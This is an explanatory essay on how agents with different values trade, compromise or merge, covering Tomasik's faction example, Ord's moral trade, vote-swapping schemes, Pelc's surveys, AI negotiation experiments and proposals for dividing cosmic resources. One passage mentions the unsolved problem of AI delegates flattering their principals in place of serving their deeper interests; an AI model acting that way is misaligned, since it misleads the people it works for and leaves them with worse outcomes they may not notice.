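# Trade, moral trade and merged values among AI-empowered agents, and what they do to the diversity of values

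## What is the difference between trading, compromising and merging?

Agents that want different things can trade by exchanging resources, compromise by agreeing on a policy that both will follow, or merge by handing what they own to a single agent that pursues a mixture of their goals. Economists have long studied bargaining among people, firms and states. Writers on AI took up the subject because advanced AI could make all of these deals far easier to make, and because AI systems may one day bargain for themselves as well as for people.

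The choice between trading, compromising and merging can affect the parties' values as well as their profits. Two traders who swap goods keep their own values, whereas two parties that merge no longer exist separately. *AI-empowered agents* are people, groups or AI systems that have advanced AI to find, negotiate, verify and enforce deals for them. If they come to settle most of their differences by bargaining, the kind of bargain they favour will help determine how many distinct value systems remain.

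### Two factions and one planet

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two factions racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, and assumes the winner can impose its values on everything within reach. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. The animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if that means eliminating most wild habitat.

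We need each side's *utility function* to say what a deal is worth to it. This is a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents what an agent wants, including how it weighs risks. Tomasik gives each faction 100 for total victory and 0 for total defeat. The scale is arbitrary, so a 60 for one faction can't be compared with a 60 for the other. But the numbers do reflect each faction's attitude to gambles, so a faction finds an outcome with utility 50 exactly as good as a coin toss between victory and defeat.

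The factions are equally strong, so each has a 50% chance of winning and fighting is worth 50 to each. These values are the *disagreement point*, what each party gets if there is no deal. The welfarists offer to get rid of 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. They would keep some of every species to preserve diversity, and add robot animals and simulated wilderness without the pain. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists might find this about 60% as good as complete victory. Each side then has a certain 60 instead of a gamble worth 50. A change that at least one party prefers and no party considers worse is a *Pareto improvement*, and the ten extra points each side gets, by its own standard, are its *gains from trade*.

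The gains come from a difference in priorities. The ecologists care more about variety and large animals than about the number of termites, so the welfarists can get much of what they want while the ecologists lose little. If each side counted every animal equally, removing 60% of them would give the welfarists 60% of what they want and the ecologists 40%. Tomasik makes the same point with two machines, one of which wants only paperclips and the other only staples. Their values are *linear*, meaning that twice the resources are always twice as good. A guaranteed split of two thirds to one third is worth exactly as much to them as two-to-one odds of winning everything, so they gain nothing from a deal unless some resources suit one product better than the other. Other agents have *saturating* values, which a limited amount of resources almost fully satisfies. Someone who only wants one immortal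 copy of herself should gladly swap a small chance of owning the galaxy for a certainty of that one copy.

A deal can leave an agent worse off than fighting. If an agent valued a brain by the square of its size, half of all matter would give it only a quarter of the maximum value, so it would prefer an even chance of winning all the matter. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

Changing the disagreement point changes the terms, even when nobody's values change. Tomasik supposes that the best available deals lie on a curve, E = 100 − W²/100, where W is the welfarists' utility and E the ecologists'. This curve is the *Pareto frontier*, where one side can gain only if the other loses. The 60/60 deal falls a little short of it, since a W of 60 would allow an E of 64. If the ecologists now have an 80% chance of winning the race, they will refuse any deal worth less than 80 to them, and the welfarists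 will refuse any deal worth less than 20. Many deals remain, and one standard way to choose among them is the mathematician John Nash's rule, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. Here that is roughly 34 for the welfarists and 88 for the ecologists. Both sides gain, the welfarists by more points, but the future is still mostly what the ecologists want. Such a deal is a Pareto improvement, but it need not be fair. Tomasik accepts that bargains of this kind follow power, and he describes them as "might makes right".

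### Exchange, joint policy, merger

People use the word "compromise" for almost any deal, so it helps to sort deals by how much independence they leave the parties.

*Exchange* leaves the most diversity of values. Suppose the factions have divided the planet and each governs half. The welfarists hold a mountain range with bears in it, and the ecologists hold a stretch of cropland full of mice, which they don't much care for. If they swap, each gets a share that suits it better and does as it likes there, so the ecologists can let the bears keep hunting. When the parties trade for moral reasons and each thinks the world better or its obligations better met afterwards, the philosopher Toby Ord calls the exchange a *moral trade*. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of Bob agreeing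 to start recycling if Annie stops littering. Bob and Annie are swapping promises about conduct, so the line between an exchange and a joint policy is not perfectly sharp.

In a *joint policy*, each party keeps its values but agrees to limits on its conduct. The 60/60 deal is an example, because both factions live on the same planet under the same plan, though each would still prefer a different one. Tomasik gives a smaller example, in which a robotics company trains its robots with an effective algorithm that makes them suffer, and campaigners want the algorithm outlawed. The legislature decides that the company may use it only after showing an ethics committee a clear need, and neither side changes its mind about robots.

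This is also the weakness of a joint policy, because each party still wants what it wanted before and may be tempted to break the deal once it has benefited. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested AI agents in this position using a small board game. Two players cross a four-by-four board and give up a chip of the matching colour for each square. One starts with red chips and the other with blue. A player scores 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip left over, and tries to maximise only its own score.

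In one version of the game, the players swap chips on the spot. In another, they promise to pay for each other's later moves, but they can break the promise. In other versions, they negotiate a contract before the first move. Under one type of contract, software makes the agreed payments automatically, and a player who can't cover a payment scores zero. Under another, the players share the points for finishing, which gives a player who could finish alone a reason to help one who can't. The agents otherwise did poorly when only one player could finish alone.

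Wyse and colleagues found that contracts the agents negotiated themselves could produce better cooperative results than ordinary trading. The game is simple, and each model played against a copy of itself, so the two players competed for chips but had no deeper difference in values. Still, the game isolates the benefit of binding agreements, which let parties achieve some gains they couldn't get by only swapping what they already have.

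In a *merger*, neither party stays independent. Dai (2008), in a short mailing-list post titled *trade or merge?*, described two AIs creating a third that optimises a weighted average of their utility functions, and then transferring all their information and physical assets to it. This average is the *merged utility function*. Our two factions might build a custodian that gives each side's utility a weight of one half. It would score total victory for either faction at 50 and the 60/60 plan at 60, so it would carry out the plan.

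A merger and a joint policy can therefore look identical in practice. But under a joint policy, the ecologists remain a separate party with their own resources, so they can demand new terms if the robot animals prove disappointing. After a merger, only the custodian remains and it holds all the resources, so nobody can withdraw.

### What advanced AI changes

Most deals that would benefit both sides never happen, because finding a partner, negotiating, drafting terms and checking that each side complies take time and money. Economists call these burdens transaction costs, and since Ronald Coase's work in the 1930s they have used them to explain why firms and markets look as they do. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost.

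Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes more concrete designs. An AI delegate learns what its principal wants and negotiates with other delegates through a neutral mediator, which can hear each side's secrets without passing them on. If a dispute follows, an AI adjudicator settles it cheaply. For verification, two organisations hire an AI auditor that reads one side's confidential files, answers only the agreed questions, and then has its copy deleted. Such an auditor would matter a great deal to joint policies, since few parties will bind themselves to a rule if they can't tell whether the other side is keeping it. Forethought acknowledges that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation doesn't exist yet, and that nobody knows how to make a delegate reliably serve its principal's deeper interests instead of flattering the principal.

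AI agents can already haggle over simple goods. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its Claude models buy and sell personal belongings for 69 of its employees, with no human involvement once bargaining began. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and that people then exchanged the goods. In parallel runs, the company secretly gave some participants a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Participants rated deals by either model as equally fair, so people with weaker agents may not notice that they are getting worse deals. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found large disparities between models in simulated consumer negotiations.

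Agents also won't lower every cost. *Agent-to-Agent Finance (2026)* describes a trade-off in which agents make contracting cheaper but add new costs of verification and governance. *An Economy of AI Agents (2025)* raises the possibility that so many agents searching at once will cause congestion and cancel the savings. Forethought, by contrast, expects superintelligence to allow "iron-clad contracts" and make transaction costs tiny compared with the gains. That forecast is about systems nobody has built, and the experiments so far have involved second-hand goods and game points rather than parties who disagree about what the future is for.

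Who is bargaining also matters. When a person uses an AI delegate, only the person's values count, and the delegate is supposed to have no goals of its own. But people can't hand over their utility functions, because they have never written them down. Shahidi and colleagues note that nobody could practically rank the whole Netflix catalogue, let alone every possible future. A group of people could merge only by entrusting their resources to an agent built on an estimate of what they want. Two AI systems with explicit goals could combine those goals directly, which is the case Dai had in mind.

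### Diversity of whom, and of what

"Diverse values" can mean two things. *Diversity of value-holders* is the number and variety of independent agents that hold different values and control resources. *Diversity of outcomes* is the variety of lives, projects and things created with those resources. The two do not have to rise and fall together.

The custodian is one agent with one goal, so the diversity of value-holders is as low as it can be. But half of that goal comes from people who love species diversity, so the custodian keeps patches of every ecosystem alongside the robots and the simulations. If the welfarists had won the race outright, the planet would have far less variety.

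In the opposite case, two groups keep their different values but use their resources in the same way. Hedonists think that only pleasure is good in itself, while objective-list theorists think that other things, such as wisdom, are good whether or not anyone enjoys them. Forethought suggests that the two camps might agree to create a shared society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise. This would be a *hybrid good*, a single use of resources that serves two value systems at once, though neither as well as a use chosen for that system alone. If the hybrid comes close enough to both ideals, the two views are *resource-compatible*, meaning that the same total resources can almost fully satisfy both. If each camp keeps its own half of the galaxy and fills it with these beings, the whole galaxy will have the same way of life, even though the two camps still disagree about why it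 is good.

Tomasik describes the same choice in space settlement. Before anyone launches the first self-replicating probes, the factions could take separate regions and each build what it likes, or they could agree on one "compromise payload" and spread it everywhere. The shared payload would remove the temptation to cheat by settling more than one's share. The factions could survive either way, but only separate regions would let the settlements differ from place to place.

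Counting agents can also overstate the diversity of values. Dai imagines a group of minds that can't fuse but can rewrite themselves, and that agree to adopt one combined utility function. A thousand such minds would have no more diversity of values than a single agent.

### Coexistence or blending

Writers have opposite expectations of what will happen if AI agents make deals easy to reach. Some expect people with different values to coexist profitably. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines that every person has a tireless AI advocate. A delivery truck's agent finds that the parents of an asthmatic child have set a price on diesel fumes in their street, and it pays or takes another route. Ten thousand residents form a bargaining coalition against a factory almost instantly. People stay as different as they were, but get along better because they can negotiate over things that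 used to require a ban. Krier still wants a state to enforce the contracts and to forbid what no one should be able to buy, such as a man-made pandemic. Obadia (2026), which sets out a research programme for the British funding agency ARIA, also envisions many agents with their own objectives rather than one all-powerful AI.

The other expectation is that values will gradually blend. Dai suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single agent, because its members would have to verify that agent's goal only once, while building it, whereas traders must keep spending resources on every deal. Values could also blend more slowly, if parties bind more and more of their conduct to shared policies until they all act almost alike.

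Both expectations assume that cooperation gets easier, so which one is right depends largely on where the improvement is greatest. If bargaining and enforcement come to require almost no effort or resources, agents have little reason to give up their independence to avoid them. If they remain noticeably demanding while checking the goals of a newly built agent becomes easy, merging starts to look like the better option.

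## How can people with opposed moral views both gain from a deal?

People who disagree about right and wrong can both gain if each gives way on something that matters more to the other. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends who do this. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants farm animals to suffer less. She also cares about global poverty, though less, and gives about $100 a year to fight it. Paul gives a tenth of his income to the poor, thinks animals don't matter morally, and eats meat because it is slightly more convenient. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty.

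Paul will gladly give up meat to send several hundred dollars a year to poor people, though he wouldn't have done it for the animals' sake. Victoria gives this modest sum, which is more than she would have given for the sake of the poor, because it roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. Each does something that they mind little and the other values highly. If they had cared about the two causes in the same proportions, neither would have had such an easy favour to offer.

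Ord defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". Two charities that swap a car for a website redesign don't qualify, even if their morals differ, because their different needs make the swap worthwhile. Someone who objects to eating meat could pay a stranger to stop eating it. Ord calls this a mixed moral trade, since the stranger agrees only for the money. He calls a trade "pure" when both parties think it morally better. Economists already count moral preferences among the preferences that people trade on, so moral trade isn't new in theory. But Ord finds strikingly little of it in practice, and almost no institutions that arrange it.

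### Cancelling out

Both parties can gain even if they want opposite outcomes on the same issue. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. If the campaigns are equally effective, the two gifts cancel out. Both of them think well of Oxfam, so each does better by their own standard if they both send the money there instead.

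The campaigns needn't be equally effective. Suppose each colleague believes that their own side gets twice as much out of a dollar as the other side does. Each then expects the two gifts together to help their own side as much as an unopposed $500 would. The deal sends $2,000 to Oxfam instead, so both should accept if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their campaign. The sums needn't match either. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, he could redirect $1,000 to Oxfam in exchange for Rebecca doing the same, and give his campaign the other $9,000.

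Sometimes no simple deal benefits both parties, so they have to construct one. Ord imagines two people who each plan to spend Sunday afternoon on their own moral project. They would get more done together, but each would rather work alone than help with the other's project. If working alone is worth 10 to each, and teaming up is worth 16 to the person whose project they choose and 8 to the helper, then the helper loses 2 whichever project they choose. But if they toss a coin to choose the project, teaming up is worth 12 to each of them on average. Taking turns gives the same average if the chance comes up every week. Or the person whose project they choose could make a side payment, such as a donation to a charity the helper picks.

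Tomasik applies similar reasoning to rivals for power. His deep ecologists and animal welfarists gained by compromise because they cared about different parts of nature. Rivals who want exactly the same thing can also gain, because fighting harms them. In his example, two evenly matched bull seals compete for a harem of 100 cows. Each seal gets 50 cows on average from a fight and 50 from an even split, but only the fight causes injuries. If the injuries are as bad for each seal as losing ten cows, a fight is worth only 40 cows to each, and both do better with any split that gives each at least 41. Rebecca and Christopher are an extreme case, because their contest would use up everything they put into it.

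Seals and states still fight when a deal could benefit both sides. Tomasik suggests this may be because rivals disagree about who would win, and because each may have reason to deceive the other about its strength.

### Duties and prohibitions

Victoria and Paul each care mainly about whether their goals are achieved. Many people also believe that certain acts are forbidden or required for them personally. Philosophers call such a view deontological, whereas a consequentialist judges acts by their outcomes. Some deals are impossible for deontologists because they can't agree to do something they think is forbidden, whatever they would get in return.

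They may also want less from other people. If Victoria cared mostly about not eating meat herself, she would offer Paul less to change his diet. Ord thinks she would still offer something, because anyone who thinks it wrong to make animals suffer presumably has some wish for them not to suffer.

A strict deontologist might also object that when Paul gives up meat for the sake of the poor, his motive leaves the act without moral worth. Ord replies that Victoria's act of persuading him may have moral worth, and that societies already give people non-moral reasons to behave well, such as the threat of jail for murder. Virtue ethicists, who care most about character, might hope that the habit of avoiding meat will eventually make Paul more compassionate.

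A strict sense of duty can also make someone a better trading partner. A person who thinks it always wrong to break a promise will keep a deal even when nobody is watching. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, people should break a deal if they could do so without penalty or loss of reputation and put the resources to better use. Consequentialists may therefore be the hardest to trust, even though their theory makes moral trade most attractive.

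### Broken promises and feigned values

Victoria can't check Paul's every meal the way a greengrocer's customer can check the apples before paying. Ord calls this a problem of *factual trust*, and ordinary commerce offers several remedies. The friends can show each other receipts, or end the deal as soon as either stops complying, which gives both a reason to comply if they want it to continue. They can also deposit money that they lose if they're caught cheating. A large enough deposit deters cheating even when a cheat has a good chance of getting away with it.

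The political scientist Pelc, in *Who’s Afraid of Moral Trade?*, a draft he presented at UCLA's GRIPE seminar in January 2025, gives a formula that shows how strong the temptation to cheat can be. A Democrat and a Republican each have $100, which they can give to their own party or to public parks. Each one's utility is

U = γ × (gift to own party − gift to rival party) + α × (total given to parks)

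Here γ measures how strongly that person cares about the party contest, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the value of a dollar for the parks. If both give to their parties, the gifts cancel and U is 0. If both give to the parks, U is 200α. This doesn't depend on γ, so a fanatic gains as much as a moderate from a deal that both sides keep. But a cheat who gives to the party while the other pays for parks gets 100γ + 100α, which is more than 200α whenever γ is larger than α. The honest partner gets 100α − 100γ. By this formula, stronger convictions increase both the temptation to cheat and the loss from being cheated.

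Receipts and deposits can't solve the other problem, which Ord calls *counterfactual trust*. Victoria has to believe that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian without the deal, and Paul may not know that himself. A long agreement makes this harder, because nobody can say what he would otherwise have been eating in ten years. Ord advises keeping deals short, perhaps a year, and making them with friends or people of known character.

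Strangers have an incentive to exploit this uncertainty. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Others might exaggerate how strongly they hold a view, so that giving way looks like a bigger concession and gets them better terms. Pelc thinks this makes it hard for traders to believe each other. A fixed rate helps, because people who can only cancel donations dollar for dollar can't improve their terms by exaggerating. But it rules out some good deals between unequal campaigns. Ord suggests that a more advanced market could let donors name their own rate, for instance by offering to cancel each dollar against 80 cents for the other side.

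Ord accepts that feigned values could destroy much of the benefit of moral trade in some areas, but he doubts they would make it harmful overall, because people would stop making offers that they believed did more harm than good. His argument assumes that people would find out when their offers did harm. A vegetarian who pays a hundred strangers to give up meat can't easily tell how many of them started eating it to get paid. And when someone adopts a practice only to be paid for dropping it, their offer to drop it is close to a threat.

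Advanced AI would probably help more with factual trust than with counterfactual trust. An AI auditor could confirm Victoria's donations without revealing the rest of her finances. But it could judge whether Paul was conceding anything only by predicting what he would have eaten without the deal, perhaps better than he could himself.

### Swapping votes

Legislators with opposed moral views often make deals. An independent senator whose vote is decisive may support several government bills in return for one policy she cares about deeply. Legislators bargain repeatedly and can see how their partners vote, which solves most of the factual trust problem.

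Ordinary voters find it harder to trade votes. In the 2000 US presidential election, some voters in closely fought states preferred the Green candidate Ralph Nader to the Democrat Al Gore, but preferred both to George W. Bush. Voting for Nader there could help Bush win. Gore supporters in safe states had almost no chance of changing the result. Two such voters could gain from swapping votes, as much because of where they lived as because of their beliefs. Gore would gain a vote in a closely fought state, and Nader would keep the same national total, so the swap wouldn't hurt his attempt to reach the 5% that would have qualified his party for federal funding.

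Several websites matched such voters. Four days after voteswap2000.com opened, California's secretary of state threatened to prosecute its owners, and they switched off the matching, according to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Porter v. Bowen*. The court ruled in 2007, long after the election, that the First Amendment protects vote swapping.

In 2024 a campaign called Swap Your Vote revived the idea for Americans who wanted to defeat Donald Trump but objected to Kamala Harris's position on the war in Gaza. For each swing-state vote for Harris, it promised two protest votes in safe states. Votebeat's *Vote-swapping returned in 2024 amid protest movement* (2024) reports that the organisers said they had matched around 15,000 people. The day before the election, Swap Your Vote (2024) had put the figure at just over 8,000. Both figures are for people matched, and nobody knows how many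 of them then voted as they had promised. The campaign started only about two weeks before election day, when many people had already voted. Trump won every swing state, and the Greens again fell short of 5%.

British voters also swap votes. Before the general election of July 2024, Byline Times (2024) reported that organisers expected tens of thousands of people to take part. Compass, a campaign group that wants proportional representation, says its own scheme had participants in 425 constituencies and swapped hundreds of votes in seats such as Lewes.

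Secret ballots make these vote swaps impossible to verify. According to its *FAQ*, the British site Swap My Vote checks phone numbers, puts partners in touch and sends them a link for reporting that they have voted. It also asks them not to photograph their ballots. Users must otherwise trust each other. It is no easier to check how a partner would have voted without the deal. A swing-state voter who had already decided on Harris could pose as a Green and get two protest votes in exchange for a vote they would have cast anyway.

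Stronger enforcement would make vote swaps more reliable, but it might also create legal trouble. The election lawyer Richard Hasen told Votebeat that one argument for treating swaps as legal is that nobody can enforce them. The appeals court distinguished swapping from vote buying because no money or other thing of value changed hands, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

### Cancelling donations

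Eric Zolt, a law professor at UCLA, tried to build a market for people like Rebecca and Christopher. On his platform, Repledge, supporters of opposing presidential candidates would pledge money and each name a charity. The platform would send matched pledges to the charities and only the surplus to a candidate. In an example from the US Federal Election Commission's opinion *AO 2015-08* (2015), one candidate's supporters pledge $1,000 and the other's pledge $700, so $1,400 goes to charity and the remaining $300 goes to the first candidate.

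Repledge would have solved the problem of factual trust by placing a hold on every donor's credit card for a drive of one or two weeks, then dividing the money by rules announced in advance. But it couldn't have known what the donors would otherwise have done. Suppose a Democrat has already decided to give $100 to a children's hospital. She pledges it to the Democratic candidate instead, and a Republican's pledge matches hers. She gives up nothing, because the hospital still gets her $100, but the Republican candidate loses $100 he would have received.

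Nobody found out how common such tricks would be. The commissioners split three to three on Zolt's first request, in 2012. They approved a second in November 2015, but Pelc reports that the platform never ran because it lacked funds. Its founder had estimated it would cost $2 million, mostly for handling card payments.

Opposed donors may have reasons besides money and law for not cancelling their gifts. Tomasik suggests that each side may overrate its own effectiveness, or that the weaker side may refuse a rate that reflects its weakness. Some gifts don't cancel out, because an organisation such as Planned Parenthood provides medical services as well as lobbying. Donors may also give partly to show which side they are on, which a cancelled donation doesn't do. Two campaigns that argue honestly may improve public debate even if neither wins many converts, so Tomasik sees a better case for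 cancelling manipulative campaigns.

### Would people agree?

Pelc tested whether people object to such deals in principle. He asked 2,244 Americans to imagine having $100 for a political cause and meeting Taylor, who wants to give $100 to the opposite cause. A friend suggests that both give to a charity instead, such as a children's hospital. Half the participants considered a deal between Democrats and Republicans, and 86.2% of them said they would accept, compared with 73% of the other half, who considered a deal between supporters and opponents of abortion rights.

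Participants also chose their main reason for hesitating. In the party version, 305 of 1,122 people said they didn't trust Taylor to keep the deal. Another 204 had a moral objection, either that they would be betraying their beliefs or that people shouldn't make deals about such things at all. In the abortion version, more people had a moral objection (329) than distrusted Taylor (256).

Before making their choice, some participants read that members of Congress routinely trade votes. Pelc expected this to make moral trade seem more normal, but it made people less willing to trade. The effect appeared among those who leaned towards deontological reasoning but not among those who leaned towards consequentialism. Perhaps the comparison with Congress made the deal look like selling one's principles. Tomasik cites related research on "sacred values", in which offers of money made people less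 willing to compromise, although they would sometimes give up one sacred value for another.

Pelc meant his second survey to be a harder test. In the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, he offered 2,139 Democrats and Republicans a similar deal, with public parks as the less exciting alternative. Just over 83% accepted, including 88% of moderates and 78% of strong partisans. Acceptance was almost the same whether he described the other person as moderate or strongly committed.

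These figures probably overstate how many real deals people would make, because nobody had money at stake and strong partisans, the people most likely to donate, were less willing. Still, if most people have no objection in principle, missing institutions and the difficulty of trusting a stranger explain much of why moral trade is rare. Organisations that can overcome those problems do make such deals. In 1987 the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. Pelc counts more than 140 such debt-for-nature swaps since then.

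### Trading without agreeing

None of these deals requires anyone to change their mind. Paul can go on thinking that animals don't matter, and Rebecca and Christopher can go on disagreeing about guns. If Paul came to share Victoria's view, he would give up meat without a deal, and she would have no reason to offer him anything. Pelc also tested whether a completed deal reduces hostility between the parties. He told some participants that the other side had accepted before asking how they felt about that side, and found no statistically significant change.

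A deal can make people act more alike even when their beliefs don't change. Victoria and Paul end up with the same diet, and both gun campaigns lose a donor. Outsiders may also think the deal makes things worse, since it has to satisfy only the people who make it.

Moral trade works best when people care intensely about different things. Pelc imagines a population in which each person cares about a single, different issue, and deals take no money or effort to make. Each person could then get everyone else's full cooperation on their own issue, and all would do as well as if they had agreed from the start. Political polarisation makes this harder, because once every issue is tied to one party or the other, opponents struggle to find a third cause that both support.

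But moral traders have little reason to want their differences to last. Pelc contrasts them with a Jewish and a Christian colleague who cover each other's shifts on holy days. Neither minds what the other believes, and both benefit because their holy days differ. Victoria thinks Paul is wrong about animals, so although she gains from trading with him, she would gain more if he came to agree with her.

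## How much could different value systems gain by dividing a very rich future?

Victoria and Paul each had to make a small sacrifice, but parties that want different resources may not have to give up anything that matters to them. Suppose a civilisation can reach 100 units of resources, 1 of them near Earth and 99 in distant galaxies. One party values only the nearby unit, perhaps because its members want to keep living ordinary lives at home. The other values all 100 units equally. If they split both the nearby and the distant resources in half, each gets 50% of what it wants. If the first party then swaps its 49.5 distant units for the other half of the nearby one, it gets 100% of what it wants and the second gets 99%.

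They could also settle on a different price. The expansive party would lose nothing by selling its half of the nearby unit for half a distant one, and the home-loving party would lose nothing by giving up all its distant units in exchange. Even a home-loving party that starts with only 1% of everything can get all it wants. It owns 0.01 of the nearby unit and 0.99 distant units, and it can trade those distant units one for one for the rest of the nearby unit. The other party still has 99 units, as many as it started with.

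In *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of Forethought imagine a deal like this over whole galaxies. Most people might want a common-sense utopia, a society like ours without its worst problems. A smaller group might be total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach, both get a future close to the best they could imagine. They would probably have to agree long before anyone reached those other galaxies. According to a footnote in the collected series, *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), they would mostly be trading options and other claims on resources nobody has reached yet.

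### Which differences would last

People often trade because they disagree about facts. For example, an investor who expects a share's price to fall may sell it to one who expects the price to rise. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such trades could become rarer, because investors with superintelligent advisers would disagree less often about what will happen. But people with good advice would still want different things, so Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that four other reasons to trade would remain.

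Groups can want different locations, as in the example above, or different kinds of resources. Some might want star systems with rocky planets they could live on, while others want to preserve the most beautiful regions of space.

Groups may also differ in how patient they are. A group that wants to help people alive today would give up a large claim on the far future for a smaller amount now, and a group that doesn't mind waiting should accept that trade. Finally, some groups tolerate risk better than others, and some risks will remain however advanced technology becomes. It may be impossible to find out whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, for example, so a cautious group might trade its claim there to a bolder one for little in return.

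Groups can trade even if they differ in size and in how much they care about an issue. If most people are indifferent to the welfare of digital minds, and treating those minds well costs little, the minority who care could pay the majority to do it.

### When both sides want all of it

Trade is much less useful when both parties have linear values and want the same resources. Suppose one wants to fill all 100 units with bliss and the other wants to fill them with works of art. An even split gives each party 50% of the value it would get from controlling everything. Swapping units doesn't help, because every unit is worth the same to both. They can gain only if they find a hybrid good that gives each more than half as much value per unit as its own favourite use would. Forethought considers this unlikely if each party's ideal use of resources is very specific.

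Even a perfect hybrid produces limited gains. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) points out that two parties who value resources linearly and have a galaxy each could at best double their value, by making both galaxies almost ideal for both of them. A hundredfold gain would require a single use of resources that was nearly ideal for a hundred value systems at once.

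How much a party with linear values gets from the future depends mainly on how much it owns before bargaining starts. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with linear values as in the whole population, because few people today care about things on a cosmic scale and those who do are unusually altruistic. They are not confident this would last, since wealth and AI-assisted reflection could give many other people linear values.

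Linear parties can gain far more if there are many of them and they share a second choice. Forethought imagines a million people who own a galaxy each. Each values a galaxy full of simulated copies of herself a thousand times as much as a galaxy of flourishing strangers, and cares nothing for copies of anyone else. If they all fill their galaxies with copies of themselves, each gets the value of 1,000 galaxies of strangers. If they all create the strangers instead, each gets the value of a million such galaxies, which is a thousand times better. With fewer than a thousand people, the deal would leave each of them worse off.

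The deal is also hard to keep, because each person would do slightly better still by filling her own galaxy with copies while the others kept their word. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can easily solve this problem, even with superintelligent help, and suggests that governments could tax people to fund goals they share. If the deal held, a million owners with different first choices would all create much the same thing, so outcomes would be less diverse even though the owners' values still differed.

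People with similar values may gain less from trading with each other than people with very different values. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two believers who both care most about worship but worship different gods, and a third person who cares mostly about the environment. Each believer wants people's devotion to go to their own god, and nobody can worship both gods at once in a way that satisfies both believers. Either believer could make a better deal with the environmentalist, for instance by holding services in a forest and leaving the trees alone.

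### Does wealth make people easier to satisfy?

Saturating values are much easier to accommodate. If ten value systems each needed a thousandth of all resources, a party with linear values could satisfy all ten and still keep 99%. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think a very small share of cosmic resources could give many value systems a future that is nearly ideal by their own standards.

In his 2024 essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that a huge increase in resources would make rivals less greedy. He assumes that each side's utility is the logarithm of what it owns, so every doubling is worth the same. Suppose two sides own half a unit each, and the total then grows from 1 unit to 1,000. If we count each tenfold increase as one point, a side that ends up with half the total gains 3 points, and a side that ends up with 90% gains about 3.26. It would be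 foolish to risk the 3 points in a war for another 0.26. A side whose utility is proportional to its resources would have more reason to fight, because it values 900 units 80% more than 500.

Drexler recognises a difficulty with the logarithm. By that formula, going from 50% to 90% is worth a quarter of a point however large the total is, so growth alone doesn't make the larger share less attractive. He replies that people judge a change from where they stand now. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year would care a great deal about getting $200,000, but much less about whether a windfall was $100 million or $200 million. He also accepts that more resources will do less for people who want higher status than others, and that the desire for power over others remains a problem.

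Wealth can also make people's values more linear. In one of Forethought's models, a person's utility from private spending is

√x + 0.025y

where x is the number of dollars she spends on basics such as food and shelter, and y is the number she spends on copies of herself. The next dollar spent on basics is worth 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025 when x reaches 400. She therefore spends her first $400 on basics and everything after that on copies. The dollar figures are arbitrary, but they show how someone can seem easy to satisfy when she is poor and want whole galaxies once she is rich. These wants needn't be altruistic. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people might collect galaxies for the sake of owning them, or build more and more shrines to themselves.

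So the timing of a bargain matters. MacAskill notes that if people bargained today, those with preferences like hers might get most of what they want just by securing the basics, but once they were rich, no small share would satisfy them.

### Stratified utopia

*Stratified Utopia*, an online essay from October 2025, describes in detail how people might divide the universe between what it calls mundane and exotic values. Mundane values saturate. They include weekend parties, the admiration of friends and raising children, and they concern physical things in the near future. Exotic values, such as maximising total wellbeing, keep benefiting from more resources, and they apply equally to all times and to physical and simulated worlds. Most people hold some of both.

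In a stratified utopia, mundane values get the space around Earth and exotic values get the rest. On Earth, people still drive to school and go to work, but there is no factory farming or extreme poverty. Farther out, people live for centuries. Beyond them are people with mechanical bodies, and then simulated worlds. In the most distant galaxies, matter might take whatever form best satisfies our idealised values, possibly with no conscious beings.

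The author also considers dividing time instead of space, with mundane values getting the first million years and exotic values everything afterwards. That might suit people who care only about the near future. But someone with no interest in distant galaxies may still care about her remote descendants, and wouldn't want anyone to convert them into something more efficient after the first million years.

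A small model shows why both sides might agree to the division of space. Nearby resources are worth 100 points to mundane values and distant ones 1 point, and the reverse is true for exotic values. If everything is split in half, each side gets 50.5 points, but if each side gets the resources it prefers, each gets 100. Nash's rule selects this second division, and so does the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each side the same proportion of the most it could gain.

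The author nevertheless puts the chance of a stratified utopia at only about 5%. This comes from multiplying the probabilities of four premises.

| Premise | Author's probability |
|---|---|
| Resources go to the values that want them most | 75% |
| Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when people divide the resources | 50% |
| The two kinds of values still want different resources at that point | 45% |
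| The division lasts | 30% |

The author supports the first premise by arguing that markets, negotiations and even wars tend to have this result, because each side pays or fights most for what it most wants. A reader replied that a war would more likely end with the winner taking everything. That seems right if the winner has exotic values, since it would also want Earth and have no reason to stop.

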